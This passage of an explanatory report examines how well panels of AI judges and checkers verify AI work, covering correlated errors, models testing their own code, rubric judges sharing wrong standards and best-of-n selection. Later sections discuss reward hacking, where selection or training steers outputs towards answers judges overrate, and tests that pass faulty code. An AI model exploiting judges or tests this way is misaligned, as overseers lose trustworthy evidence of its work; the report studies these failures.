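Kohli's panel and Amazon's had nearly the same error correlation, but only one of them clearly gained from voting. The way the Amazon researchers accepted labels may explain part of the difference. Another reason is that, as with the auditors compared earlier, figures for pairs don't determine how well a larger group will do. Chen proves this with an example using four questions and three models, X, Y and Z.

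| Question | Models that are wrong in panel A | Models that are wrong in panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | X |
| 2 | X and Y | Y |
| 3 | X and Z | Z |
| 4 | Y and Z | X, Y and Z |

In both panels, each of the three models is wrong on two of the four questions, and each pair of models is wrong together on one. The errors of any two models therefore have zero correlation, and the formula gives three effective votes. Yet the majority is right on one question in panel A and on three in panel B. At least one model answers each question correctly in panel A, so someone could find the right answer, while all three models are wrong on question 4 in panel B.

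Question 4 sets a limit that no clever selection can remove. A vote returns an answer that some model gave, and so does a router, which picks a model for each question, or a cascade, which passes a question to a stronger model when the first seems unsure. If every model is wrong, the result is wrong too. The accuracy of all these methods is at most 1 minus the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model misses, and so:

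largest possible gain over the best model = best model's error rate − all-wrong rate

Chen measured the all-wrong rate in a pool of 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some tests used only parts of that pool.

| Test | Models | Questions | All models wrong | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 94.8% |
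| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 92.1% |
| Graduate science (GPQA), multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 100% |
| Graduate science (GPQA), free response | 18 | 79 | 10 (12.7%) | 87.3% |

On the mathematics problems, the best model was wrong 16.4 percent of the time, and all 67 answers were wrong 5.2 percent of the time. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would therefore raise accuracy 11.2 percentage points above the best model's. A standard statistical model built from the pairwise correlations predicted that all the answers would be wrong 2.1 percent of the time, less than half the actual rate. Its prediction was exact for two models and became less accurate as more were added.

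These rates are based on few events, so the true figure for programming could be from 2.6 to 17.6 percent. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a question that every model misses. Chen guarded against this in programming by keeping only problems whose accepted solution passed the tests.

The multiple-choice format matters a lot on the science questions. A model that has no idea of the answer still picks the right one of four options a quarter of the time, and if 52 models guessed independently, the chance that all of them missed would be less than one in a million. At least one model is therefore almost always right, but a lucky guess looks no different from the wrong answers, so the 100 percent ceiling is mostly unattainable.

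Lucky guesses became rare when Chen asked the same questions without answer options. Average accuracy fell from 66 to 51 percent among the 11 models that took both versions. Part of the rise in the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model missed, may come from the smaller pool, since 18 models have fewer chances than 52 to include a right answer. The rate also depends on how strictly the answers are graded. Chen had five AI judges grade them using a reference answer, and the all-wrong rate was 3.8 percent if one judge's approval was enough and 24.1 percent if all five had to approve. Most work that firms want checked, such as a report or a program, is closer to free response than to multiple choice.

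The same limit applies to verdicts. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 5.1 percent of the MNLI items, so choosing a correct judge for every other item would have given 94.9 percent accuracy. The panel reached only 72.0 percent, mostly because judges who were right were outvoted by the rest.

### When a model agrees with itself

A cheaper kind of panel asks one model the same question many times and takes the most common answer. Many systems also treat agreement among the answers as a measure of confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this with 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The participants asked each question 50 times, using competition mathematics problems and GPQA's graduate science questions.

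Higher agreement was associated with more correct answers, but only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 (1 would be a perfect match). The largest model agreed with itself most and gained least from it. At least 40 of its 50 answers were the same on 77 percent of its GPQA results, and 48 percent of those majority answers were wrong, compared with 28 percent for the middle-sized model when instructed to reason step by step.

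Asking a model the same question repeatedly reduces random errors but not consistent ones. On 28 percent of the science questions, the largest model was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, even though they had written their own prompts. Some of this agreement reflected the position of the answer options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options, the content of the largest model's majority answer stayed the same in only 56 percent of cases. Some of the questions may also have faulty answer keys.

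GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and doesn't reason at length before answering, but a smaller test on newer Claude models showed a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time on 88 percent of 48 science questions, and 36 percent of those answers were wrong, compared with 20 percent for the less consistent Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as their general preferences among the options would predict. These samples are small, but the overlap is in line with what Kim and colleagues found on the leaderboards.

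Self-agreement is more useful for deciding when to stop sampling answers. In a simulation, Ding stopped once a consensus had formed, which took 60 percent fewer answers than using all 50 and gave the same error rate.

### When a panel is worth its price

For routine labelling, a panel can be worth the cost. Amazon's 21 configurations cost $290.50 in total, or about 2.3 cents per product. If the best single configuration cost an average share, the other 20 added about $277. On the measured accuracies, they avoided 395 errors, at 70 cents each. If the panel's true lead was half as large, each avoided error cost $1.40, which is cheap if an error means a customer returns a laptop stand. On SNLI, by contrast, paying for all nine of Kohli's judges would have given a worse result than using Claude alone.

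The gain depends on the judges being about equally good. Chen took every group of three from 15 models and found that a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones. This happened because two weaker models often outvoted a stronger one. When Chen restricted the pool to six models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best of them by an average of 2.7 points. Chen also tried four routers, which pick a model for each question, but they captured almost none of the possible gain, and one always chose the best overall model.

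Most of the benefit comes from the first few judges. Five of Kohli's nine judges provided 90 percent of the full panel's effective votes. In Scarinci and colleagues' study, three models with three prompts each averaged 93.7 percent, 1.5 points below the full panel. A firm that has labels for a few hundred typical items can compare a small panel with its best member before paying for more judges. Without labels, three comparable models from different developers are a reasonable default, mainly because they protect against one bad choice or one broken judge.

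After that, outside evidence usually helps more than another opinion. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) replaced one vote in panels that judged code with a test suite's result. The effective number of votes hardly changed, but accuracy rose by 10.4 to 23.3 percentage points on decisions with a one-vote margin. Accuracy could not change on other decisions, because replacing one vote can reverse a 5–4 decision but not a 6–3 one. A firm with expensive tests could therefore get the same benefit by running them only when the margin is one vote.

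That saving depends on counting the test as one vote among many. Kohli's judges were unanimously wrong on 29 MNLI items, and a single dissenting vote would have changed none of those verdicts. A decisive test should instead overrule the panel. Multiplication, for example, would expose wrong factors of RSA-896 even if nine judges had approved them. Such a test is therefore worth running on some unanimous approvals too. *JuryProbe* (2026) takes this approach to factual claims. It estimates when judges without reference material are likely to accept the same falsehoods, and sends the riskiest approvals to be checked against sources.

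## Checking work when the goal or the facts are not fully written down

A decisive test can outweigh the verdict of a whole panel of judges, but someone has to write it, and it covers only what that person thought to include. Most requests leave out part of what the requester wants, so the producer and the checker have to guess the rest, and they often guess the same way.

### From an intention to an approval

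A shared guess becomes an approval in four steps.

1. A person wants something done.
2. Part of that intention becomes an instruction, a rubric or a test. The rest stays unwritten, often because it seems too obvious to mention.
3. The producer fills the gap with a natural assumption. The checker works from the same text and makes the same assumption.
4. The checker finds that the work fits the assumption and approves it. The person takes the approval as evidence that the work is right.

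In the mailing-list example, the unwritten part was what the owner meant by "inactive".

When a producer and a checker agree on what an instruction means, their agreement can add little evidence that they are right, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose an instruction has two possible readings, and people who write it mean the more common one 70 percent of the time. The producer and the checker each choose the common reading 90 percent of the time, whatever the person meant. In 100 jobs they agree on 82. They are both right on 57 of those and both wrong on 25, so an agreed reading is right about 70 percent of the time. The producer alone would be right 66 percent of the time.

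As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, the two systems can make the same errors without sharing any parts. The hard jobs here are the ones where the person meant the less usual thing. A more capable checker doesn't necessarily help. If both systems always chose the common reading, they would agree on every job but be right on only 70 percent. To do better, one of them would need information about what this particular person meant.

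### One model writes the code and the tests

Running a test normally counts as outside evidence, but a test is only as good as the expected answer written into it. Coding agents now often write both the program and its tests. Wheeler, in *AI can't mark its own homework*, warns that the program can then pass its tests and still fail the user. Wheeler runs a company that sells testing software, and so has a commercial interest in this warning, but one of the examples is useful. An automated test may confirm that a button exists on a page even when something else is covering it.

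*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much worse a model's tests are when it writes them after its own code. Five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attempted programming problems from three benchmarks. The researchers kept the programs that ran but gave wrong answers, except those that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, because those faults were too easy to catch. The models then wrote tests for the remaining programs. These tests caught about 14 percent of the faults when the model wrote them in the same conversation, after the code, and about 25 percent when it wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone.

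The study separates two things a good test has to do. It must run a case on which the faulty program and a correct one give different outputs, and it must expect the correct output. Suppose a program should return the median of a list but returns the lower of the two middle numbers when the list has an even length. Running it on 1, 2, 3 and 4 meets the first requirement, because the program returns 2 and the correct median is 2.5. But if the test expects 2, it passes and the fault goes undetected. The test has to expect 2.5 to expose the fault.

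Tests written from the description alone often ran fewer of these revealing cases, yet they caught more faults, probably because models that had seen the code recorded its wrong output as the expected answer. The researchers did not check the expected answers directly. Neither the number of tests nor the share of the program they ran explained the difference. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to question its own tests, did not help. Models that had the code also made little use of the description. Tests based on both caught only about two percentage points more faults than tests based on the code alone.

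Hiding the code from the test writer takes little effort, and it does not seem to make a model invent requirements much more often. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports how often tests raised false alarms because they expected imaginary behaviour. For four models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the rate was 14 to 19 percent with the code and 16 to 18 percent with a basic description.

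Even with the code hidden, the models missed three quarters of the faults. The researchers had chosen faults that were hard to catch, and most of the models were small and cheap. But each model was also checking tasks it had already got wrong. In a new conversation, the model no longer sees its faulty code but still has the tendency that produced it. The study doesn't show how many of the remaining misses came from repeating a misreading rather than from inadequate testing.

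### Passing the tests and being accepted

Tests that people write also leave things out. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives a model a real problem report from an open-source project and runs tests on the model's proposed change, or patch. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review such patches. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

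The maintainers weren't told which patches people had written, though they may have guessed. They accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, even though all of them had been merged into the projects. METR therefore expresses each model's approval rate as a share of the human rate, so a model with 34 percent of its patches approved would score 50 percent. After this adjustment, the models' test scores still exceeded their approval scores by an average of 18 percentage points for the scikit-learn project, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

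METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. These estimates are rough, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. METR also didn't test whether an AI reviewer would have caught what the maintainers objected to. But the study does show that even a good set of tests can leave a lot to be assumed.

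Tests can also check for things that nobody asked for. OpenAI describes a SWE-bench task about a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. In the problem report, a user wants the tool to use type hints, which are notes in the code about the kind of value a variable holds. The tests try to load a function with a particular name, which isn't in the report. A model may guess the name, but a valid solution that uses a different one fails. In a separate analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI explains that such reports come from long exchanges between people, and the tests were meant to check one specific change.

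*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) tried to measure how often overly strict tests reject good work. AI judges looked for tests that required more than the task description, and the researchers loosened those tests and regraded patches that had failed. A loosened test counted only if it still failed on the unrepaired program, passed the official repair and accepted every patch that had already passed. In the main comparisons, 64 to 72 percent of the regraded patches then passed. Some of these may have been wrong, since loosening any test lets more patches through, but the result suggests that failing a test does not prove a patch is wrong.

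A maintainer's approval is closer to the real goal, but maintainers don't always check carefully before giving it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents wrote to make software faster. Of 30 such changes that projects had accepted, 18 clearly improved speed and 9 made no significant difference or slowed the program down. For 17 of 28, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow version, so passing them was no evidence of a speedup.

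Newer benchmarks try to measure the maintainers' standard directly. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, grades changes with detailed criteria for what a project would accept. A change that fails an essential criterion scores zero, and other changes earn a weighted score. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent, GPT-6 Astra 42.8 percent and the next model, Grok 4.7, 28.6 percent. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, reports that models still have trouble inferring what users want and respecting unstated limits. The scores are consistent with that, but ordinary bugs and poor design also lower them, so they don't show how much of the shortfall comes from misread intentions.

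### Judges that apply the same wrong standard

Rubrics leave gaps too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two kinds of judge that one might expect to fill those gaps differently. Three of the judges were ordinary language models that reason before they answer: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The others, Jev and the Decider, were decision models, which write no text and only give a probability for each permitted answer. Using a decision model cost from a sixteenth to less than a three-hundredth as much as using a language model.

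The judges marked 5,003 pairs, each consisting of a piece of work and a criterion. The material came from seven public benchmarks, which the researchers divided into nine panels. Two panels covered chemistry answers and chatbot replies about health, and used yes-or-no criteria. The other seven covered essays by English learners, long answers to questions, replies from assistants, and conversations with chatbots, and mostly used graded levels. Every judge read the same criteria, and human ratings served as the answer key.

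The researchers then compared Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven graded panels, 84 in all, with the three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0 percent) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Some repetition is inevitable if every judge is strict, so the researchers also measured how often each model gave that same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human rating. That rate was 50.3 percent. For the Decider's confident errors, the models repeated the wrong answer in 86.5 percent of verdicts, compared with a rate of 47.9 percent on other items.

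More reasoning and more expensive models made little difference. With high reasoning effort, the language models repeated 97.2 percent of Jev's confident errors, and more expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8 percent. The overlap also limited the benefit of a cascade that kept Jev's most confident verdicts and passed the rest to one of the three original models. Even with the best possible cut-off, the cascade gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, because it kept the cases where the other judges were most likely to share Jev's errors.

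When Rao and Callison-Burch read the errors, they found several where the raters seemed to have followed a rule that the criterion didn't contain.

| Criterion | What the judges read | What the raters seem to have done |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar in learners' essays | The top level means "native-like facility" | Compared the essays with those of other learners |
| The reply uses the fact it was given | The reply must use that fact well | Passed replies when there was no fact to use |
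| The reply is understandable | Ignore whether it is otherwise well formed | Failed some replies that contradicted themselves |
| The answer is entirely accurate | Readers can rely on it as a trusted source | Gave top marks to some answers with errors |

The essays are the clearest example of a judge understanding the work and still marking it wrongly. Jev ranked them about as well as a single human rater, but it was too harsh. In the human ratings, 36 percent of the marks were in the top two levels, compared with at most about 4 percent for Jev or any of the language models. Jev matched the human level exactly only 13 percent of the time, and 99.5 percent of its errors were too low. When the researchers raised every mark from Jev and the language models by one level, the rate of exact matches rose to between 47 and 60 percent, similar to the 51 percent rate between human raters. They chose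 that correction using the same essays, so it would probably work less well on new ones. Still, the judges might have learned the standard from a few marked essays, since the rubric did not explain it.

In another case, raters used the same written criterion to score how interesting chatbot replies were in two sets of conversations. They used the top level for 59 percent of ratings in one set and 35 percent in the other. The judges' scores were up to a full level too low on the first set and about right on the second. The raters may have used different standards for the two sets, which the judges could not have learned from the criterion, but the conversations also differed in other ways.

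Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the judges may share errors because they read criteria too literally, don't know conventions that the raters knew, share habits from training, or are reluctant to give top marks. Disagreement between raters may also matter, since 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors on panels with several raters were on items where the raters disagreed. Rao and Callison-Burch can't separate these causes because they didn't vary the criteria or give the judges examples.

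Human labels are worth checking when several models agree on a different answer, because some apparent shared errors may be mistakes in the labels. For example, two of three human raters called an answer entirely accurate when it said that LED televisions create images with light-emitting diodes. All the model judges marked it down, and DeepSeek correctly identified these televisions as LCD screens with LED lighting behind them.

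The theory of missing conventions doesn't easily explain the Decider's results. When the question was asked in one particular way, the Decider matched the human essay marks 51.0 percent of the time, essentially as often as one rater matched another, even though its instructions included no marked essays. Its training included many public datasets of human judgments, which may have taught it something about how people mark, but the researchers couldn't explain the result. It does show that a model can sometimes apply a convention that the rubric leaves out.

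### Facts that no one thought to look up

Sometimes the answer is available, but a model overlooks it on every attempt. *VeriHarness* studied this with tasks from banking, law and consulting in which an agent works through a folder of documents. Claude Opus 4.8 tried each task ten times. The researchers compared the attempts on 1,692 points that the benchmark's rubrics require, such as a figure or a legal conclusion. All ten attempts agreed on 917 of these points, but the shared answer was wrong on about 310 of those 917 (34 percent).

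The 34 percent error rate is high for unanimous answers, but some of those errors are probably omissions rather than false statements, because the study also counted it as agreement when all ten attempts left something out. The AI grader that decided which answers met the rubrics may also have made mistakes. On the points where the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74 percent of the time, while the most common answer was right only 47 percent of the time.

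In one example from the study, two of three attempts to find a company's revenue take 100 million from a draft report, and the third takes 120 million from the final version. Because the attempts disagree, the checker knows to find out which report is current. All three also give the currency as US dollars, but the figures in the source are in euros. Comparing the answers doesn't reveal this mistake, so the checker has to think to check the currency.

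The researchers therefore had a second copy of the same model challenge whatever the attempts agreed on. This copy could open files, run calculations and consult a list of common mistakes. It never overturned a point that every attempt had right. In about 70 percent of the cases where it let a shared error stand, it had checked an earlier result that was correct, and the mistake came in a later step. For example, if ten spreadsheets contain the right revenue figures but use the wrong starting year to calculate growth, a challenger that recalculates the revenue will find nothing wrong and may stop there.

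The challenge still raised Opus's average across five benchmarks, from 49.6 without help to 52.6 when the challenger's findings guided revisions. The average was 54.3 with a separate investigation of the disputed points, and 56.1 with both. The checker could start with these disputes, but checking shared answers required some knowledge of how such work usually goes wrong.

Feedback on earlier failures can supply part of that knowledge. In another experiment, the model started with an empty list of things to check for each of two benchmarks and filled it in by studying failed tasks and the grader's verdicts on them. This raised scores on new tasks by 11.0 points on one benchmark and 5.7 on the other. Both lists included a warning that a recalculation does not confirm an answer just because it matches all the attempts. The verdicts came from automated graders that used rubrics and reference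 answers the checker had never seen.

### Facts that aren't known yet

A forecast has no written answer to check it against when it is made. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies, from February to November 2026. A call was right if the price moved the predicted way over the next 20 entries in the record, about one trading month. The models did not communicate with each other. When all three made a call on the same stock, all three calls were Buy 97.0 percent of the time in calm markets and 95.6 percent after the market had fallen.

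The three models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes their three votes worth 1.03 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 59.9 percent of the time, while three independent models with the same average accuracy would have reached 64.9 percent.

As with the probability forecasts compared earlier, a high correlation is partly unavoidable here, because two models that both say Buy must be right or wrong together. Zhang's study also excludes days when any model said Hold, so it covers only days when all three predicted a direction. The figures show that the models gave the same answer, but not that they shared a particular misunderstanding.

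The lack of variety is still a problem for anyone who treats unanimity as confirmation. Zhang proves that if all the models lean strongly enough towards Buy, the accuracy of a unanimous Buy approaches the share of stocks that rise anyway. The same effect appeared in the example with two readings of an instruction, where near-constant agreement mostly reflected how often people meant the common reading. In the trading data, unanimous Buys were right 61.9 percent of the time in calm markets, when 53.2 percent of all stock periods showed a rise. After a fall, they were right 69.0 percent of the time, when 61.9 percent of all stock periods showed a rise.

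The gaps of 8.6 and 7.0 points may mean the calls contained some information. They may also reflect which stocks all three models made calls on, since the comparison covers every stock on every day. The periods overlap heavily, and the study covers one market for nine months. The three models disagreed in only 3 of the 161 cases in this comparison, far too few to show whether a dissenting vote is a useful warning.

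### What a proof checker leaves to people

Mathematics has the most reliable outside test, the proof checker, which is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. *VeriHarness* lists proof checkers and unit tests as sources of direct feedback that need no reference answer. A blind spot that two models share can't change a proof checker's result, just as it can't change the result of multiplying the factors of RSA-896.

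A proof checker needs a formal statement of the theorem, however, and someone has to translate the idea into one. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof of the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, such as 11 and 13. An AI system writes this formal version:

for every number n, there are primes p and q, both larger than n, that differ by at most 2

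The statement is easy to prove by choosing any prime larger than n and using it for both p and q. Such a prime always exists, as Euclid showed, and the difference is 0, which is at most 2. The proof checker correctly accepts this proof, but the result establishes nothing about twin primes.

A second model could easily miss the mistake. A reader who expects a statement about pairs of primes will tend to assume that p and q differ, and will see "at most 2" as a harmless way to write the condition. This is the third step of the mechanism again, with a formal statement instead of an instruction. Because the proof itself is beyond doubt, a reader may also trust the statement too much.

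The mathematician can find the problem by trying a few cases. The statement should reject 7 and 7, but it accepts them. It also accepts 2 and 3, which differ by 1. By running such tests, a computer can answer part of the question about meaning, provided someone knows which cases should fail. Using a proof checker also means people have much less to read. A proof may run to thousands of lines, but they need to study only the statement and the definitions it uses.

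### Are people any better at this?

AI checkers should be compared with real human reviewers, many of whom are in a hurry and may know less about a project's customs than a model that has read all its code. The study of supposedly faster software also shows that people sometimes accept work without evidence that it does what is claimed. Some evidence suggests that models handle incomplete requests well. When Konstantinou and colleagues repeated part of their study with deliberately vague descriptions, tests based on those descriptions still caught 11 to 14 percentage points more faults, on average, than tests written with access to the code and the full description. For some models, the vague descriptions even worked better than the originals, perhaps because the extra detail was confusing.

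This is a good argument for using a capable model to interpret a request, but a weaker one for counting a second model's agreement as confirmation. If a model finds the intended reading 95 percent of the time and misses it when the person meant something unusual, a second model with the same habits will agree with the wrong reading in those cases. A human reviewer who also has only the text may do no better. Knowing what the request was supposed to mean matters more than whether the reviewer is a human or an AI.

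Experts also disagree with each other. When METR showed maintainers human patches that other maintainers had already accepted, they rejected nearly a third. Two trained raters gave the learners' essays the same level only about half the time. When experts disagree, it is harder to judge a model's answer wrong, and some measurements of shared error will be too high.

Human disagreement often has a different pattern, though. The two raters were within one level of each other on 98 percent of the essay marks, while Jev was within one level of the human mark on 64 percent. The raters' differences largely cancel out in an average, but Jev and the language models all marked too low, so an average of their marks would also be too low. METR still found a gap between tests and maintainers after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. Where experts are deeply divided, a firm may have to decide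 whose standard it wants before it can say whether a checker is accurate.

### Where the boundary runs

Nearly every subject contains some work that an outside test can settle and some that it can't, so subjects don't divide neatly into safe ones, such as mathematics and programming, and risky ones, such as law and finance. Chen's all-wrong rates varied by subject, but they also differed greatly for the same science questions depending on whether answer options were given.

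| Subject | An outside test can settle | The test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Whether a program gives the listed outputs | Whether the project wants this change |
| Mathematics | Whether a proof follows from its premises | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Finance | Whether a growth rate matches the accounts | Whether a stock will rise next month |
| Essay marking | Whether an essay uses linking words | How strict the school means to be |

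Jev and the language models matched the human level on the learners' essays more often for cohesion than for grammar. For cohesion, the rubric named things a reader can see on the page, such as words that link one idea to the next. The judges matched the human level on 36 to 45 percent of essays, while one rater matched another on 45 percent. For grammar, the rubric used phrases such as "some errors", which leave the reader to decide how many errors are too many. The judges matched the human level on at most 19 percent of the same essays, although raters agreed with each other slightly more often on grammar than on cohesion. Other differences between the two traits may have contributed, but the clearer wording for cohesion is the simplest explanation.

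Work that can't be tested now may become testable later. A stock prediction, for example, can be checked after a month. Other work becomes testable when people write down criteria that used to be left to judgment. For the first version of the FrontierCode benchmark, maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task specifying what would make a change acceptable (Lu, Pan et al., 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Cognition then added stricter requirements for correctness and design in the second version, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent on it, compared with 54.6 percent on the first. The stricter requirements caught faults that the earlier criteria had missed, though the new tasks were also larger, which may have lowered the score too.

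AI systems can do some of this work. OpenAI notes that flaws in benchmarks have recently become easier to find, partly because models have improved. A model can point out that a test requires a function name missing from the description, but only the people behind the project can say whether that name matters to them.

Writing everything down makes most sense when many people will use the result. At an assumed $100 an hour, 40 hours of a maintainer's time costs $4,000. That is reasonable for a benchmark task that developers will use to test every new model, but far too much for a one-time job. Asking the person who requested the job about the one or two ambiguous points usually costs far less.

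## What happens when AI verdicts choose training data and outputs

Developers let AI verdicts choose which answer a user receives, which examples a model trains on, and which behaviour earns a reward, because asking the requester can settle an ambiguity in one job but nobody can ask about thousands of candidate answers. These choices favour work that the AI judge overrates and discard good work that it underrates, usually before anyone has seen it. Even if the judge's error rate stays the same, the damage can grow as it chooses among more candidates or over repeated rounds of training.

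### Choosing the best of many answers

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers to one request, a judge scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Suppose 30 percent of a model's answers are right, and the judge gives these 8 out of 10 and most wrong answers 4. But 1 percent of all answers are wrong in a way that the judge mistakes for excellence, and it gives these 10.

| Answers to choose from | A right answer wins | An overrated answer wins | Another wrong answer wins |
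|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 69% |
| 4 | 73% | 4% | 23% |
| 10 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | almost 0% |
| 300 | 5% | 95% | almost 0% |

The judge overrates one answer in 100, regardless of batch size. Having it choose among ten answers helps a great deal, because nearly every batch contains a right answer and few contain an overrated one. But 63 percent of batches of 100 contain at least one overrated answer, which beats all the right ones.

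A wider choice doesn't always make the result worse. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for the average overstatement of the winner when quality and judging errors both follow a bell curve:

overstatement = spread of the judge's errors × √(1 − reliability) × expected maximum

The spread is the standard deviation, and reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real quality. The expected maximum is the average highest value among n draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.5 for 10 draws and 2.5 for 100. If quality and errors vary equally, reliability is 0.5 and half of the winner's apparent lead is real. The winner among 100 is then better on average than the winner among 10, although the judge also overstates its quality more. The result gets worse in the table because, when the judge makes one of its rare mistakes, it gives a wrong answer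 a higher score than any right answer can get.

An ordinary test can also overstate how well a judge chooses among answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied 5,000 requests with four answers each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but its choices captured only 21 percent of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick. Much of the correlation came from differences between requests, which don't help the judge choose among answers to the same request. Within a request, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge gave equal scores in 67 percent of comparisons. In a separate test with two answers per request, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement it captured from 21 to 61 percent.

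*Time to REFLECT* (2026) found a similar weakness in judges of research agents. The judges were worse at picking a verified piece of work from a group with four to seven flawed alternatives than at picking it over a single alternative. Some of that drop is expected because there are more alternatives to beat. If the comparisons were independent, a judge that wins each one 90 percent of the time would beat all five alternatives in a group only 59 percent of the time.

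### What extra judges can remove

Adding a second judge could fix the choice among 100 answers if its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's. Most overrated answers would then get 10 from one judge and 4 from the other, and their average of 7 is below a right answer's 8. Only about 1.4 percent of batches would contain an answer that both judges overrate. But if both judges overrate the same answers, those answers still average 10 and are still chosen.

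Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, generalise this by dividing each judge's error into a part common to all the judges and a part of its own. If these parts are independent and the judges' own parts vary equally:

variance of the average error = variance of common part + (variance of own part ÷ number of judges)

Averaging judges' scores reduces the errors specific to each judge but not the error they share. If the shared error has a variance of 0.25 and each judge's own error has a variance of 0.75, the average has an error variance of 1 with one judge, 0.44 with four, and never less than 0.25. The same arithmetic underlies effective votes. Judges disagree only because of their own errors, so their scores alone can't reveal the size of the shared error.

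Afrin and Shihab then limit how far selection can exploit the average error. If the judges choose among K candidates, and ln is the natural logarithm:

average overstatement of the winner ≤ √(2 × v × ln K)

On average, the winner's true quality also falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice this amount. The formula leaves out any overrating that is equal across all answers to a request, since that can't change which answer wins.

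The guarantee assumes that the judges use a common scale, that the candidates come from a fixed source, and that the remaining errors average zero across that source. It also assumes that extreme errors are no more likely than a bell curve with variance v would allow. The errors on different candidates don't have to be independent. If the errors in the example follow a bell curve, v equals the variance of the average error and the limits are:

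| Candidates | 1 judge | 4 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

The limit rises slowly with the number of candidates, which is reassuring if v is small. But v can be much larger than the errors' ordinary variance when a judge is usually accurate and occasionally very wrong, as in the first example, so knowing the variance is not enough to apply the guarantee.

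The guarantee also covers a search that reacts to earlier scores, provided the errors on each new candidate still meet the same conditions. Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that these conditions may fail when a model keeps training on the judges' verdicts, because training can steer it towards answers the judges overrate.

In the test on real models, averaging several judges' scores gave a modest improvement. Five judges scored 32 answers from a very small model to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a right answer on 10 percent of the problems, about 2.8 percentage points more than single judges achieved on average, and the scores of the chosen answers were less inflated. A perfect chooser would have found a right answer on 37 percent. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average.

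### Filtering the next model's lessons

Developers often have a model write its own training examples and keep only those that a checker accepts. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are right, and the checker keeps 630 of them along with 120 of the 300 wrong ones. The error rate falls from 30 to 16 percent, but the remaining errors are all of a kind the checker accepts, and 70 right answers are lost.

If the next model reproduces this mix and the checker stays consistent, the checker will find no errors in what the model writes. Another round of filtering will remove nothing, even though the true error rate is still 16 percent.

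*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. The checker accepts examples that are close to what its own estimate of that relationship predicts. At first, this filtering can improve the model by removing more error from random noise than it adds through bias. After many rounds, the model converges on the checker's estimate, including any errors in it. A stricter checker changes only how quickly this happens.

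The early improvement can be large. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own filtered output. The final digits looked much like those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images, while a generator retrained without the filter deteriorated badly. A checker with more information than the model can therefore help for many rounds, even if its mistakes eventually limit the gain.

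### A cheap model that learns from its checker

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies cascades in which a cheap model answers every question and a checker decides which answers to replace with a stronger model's. The cheap model can then train on the replacements so that it needs less help in future. In a riskier version, it also trains on its own answers that the checker accepted.

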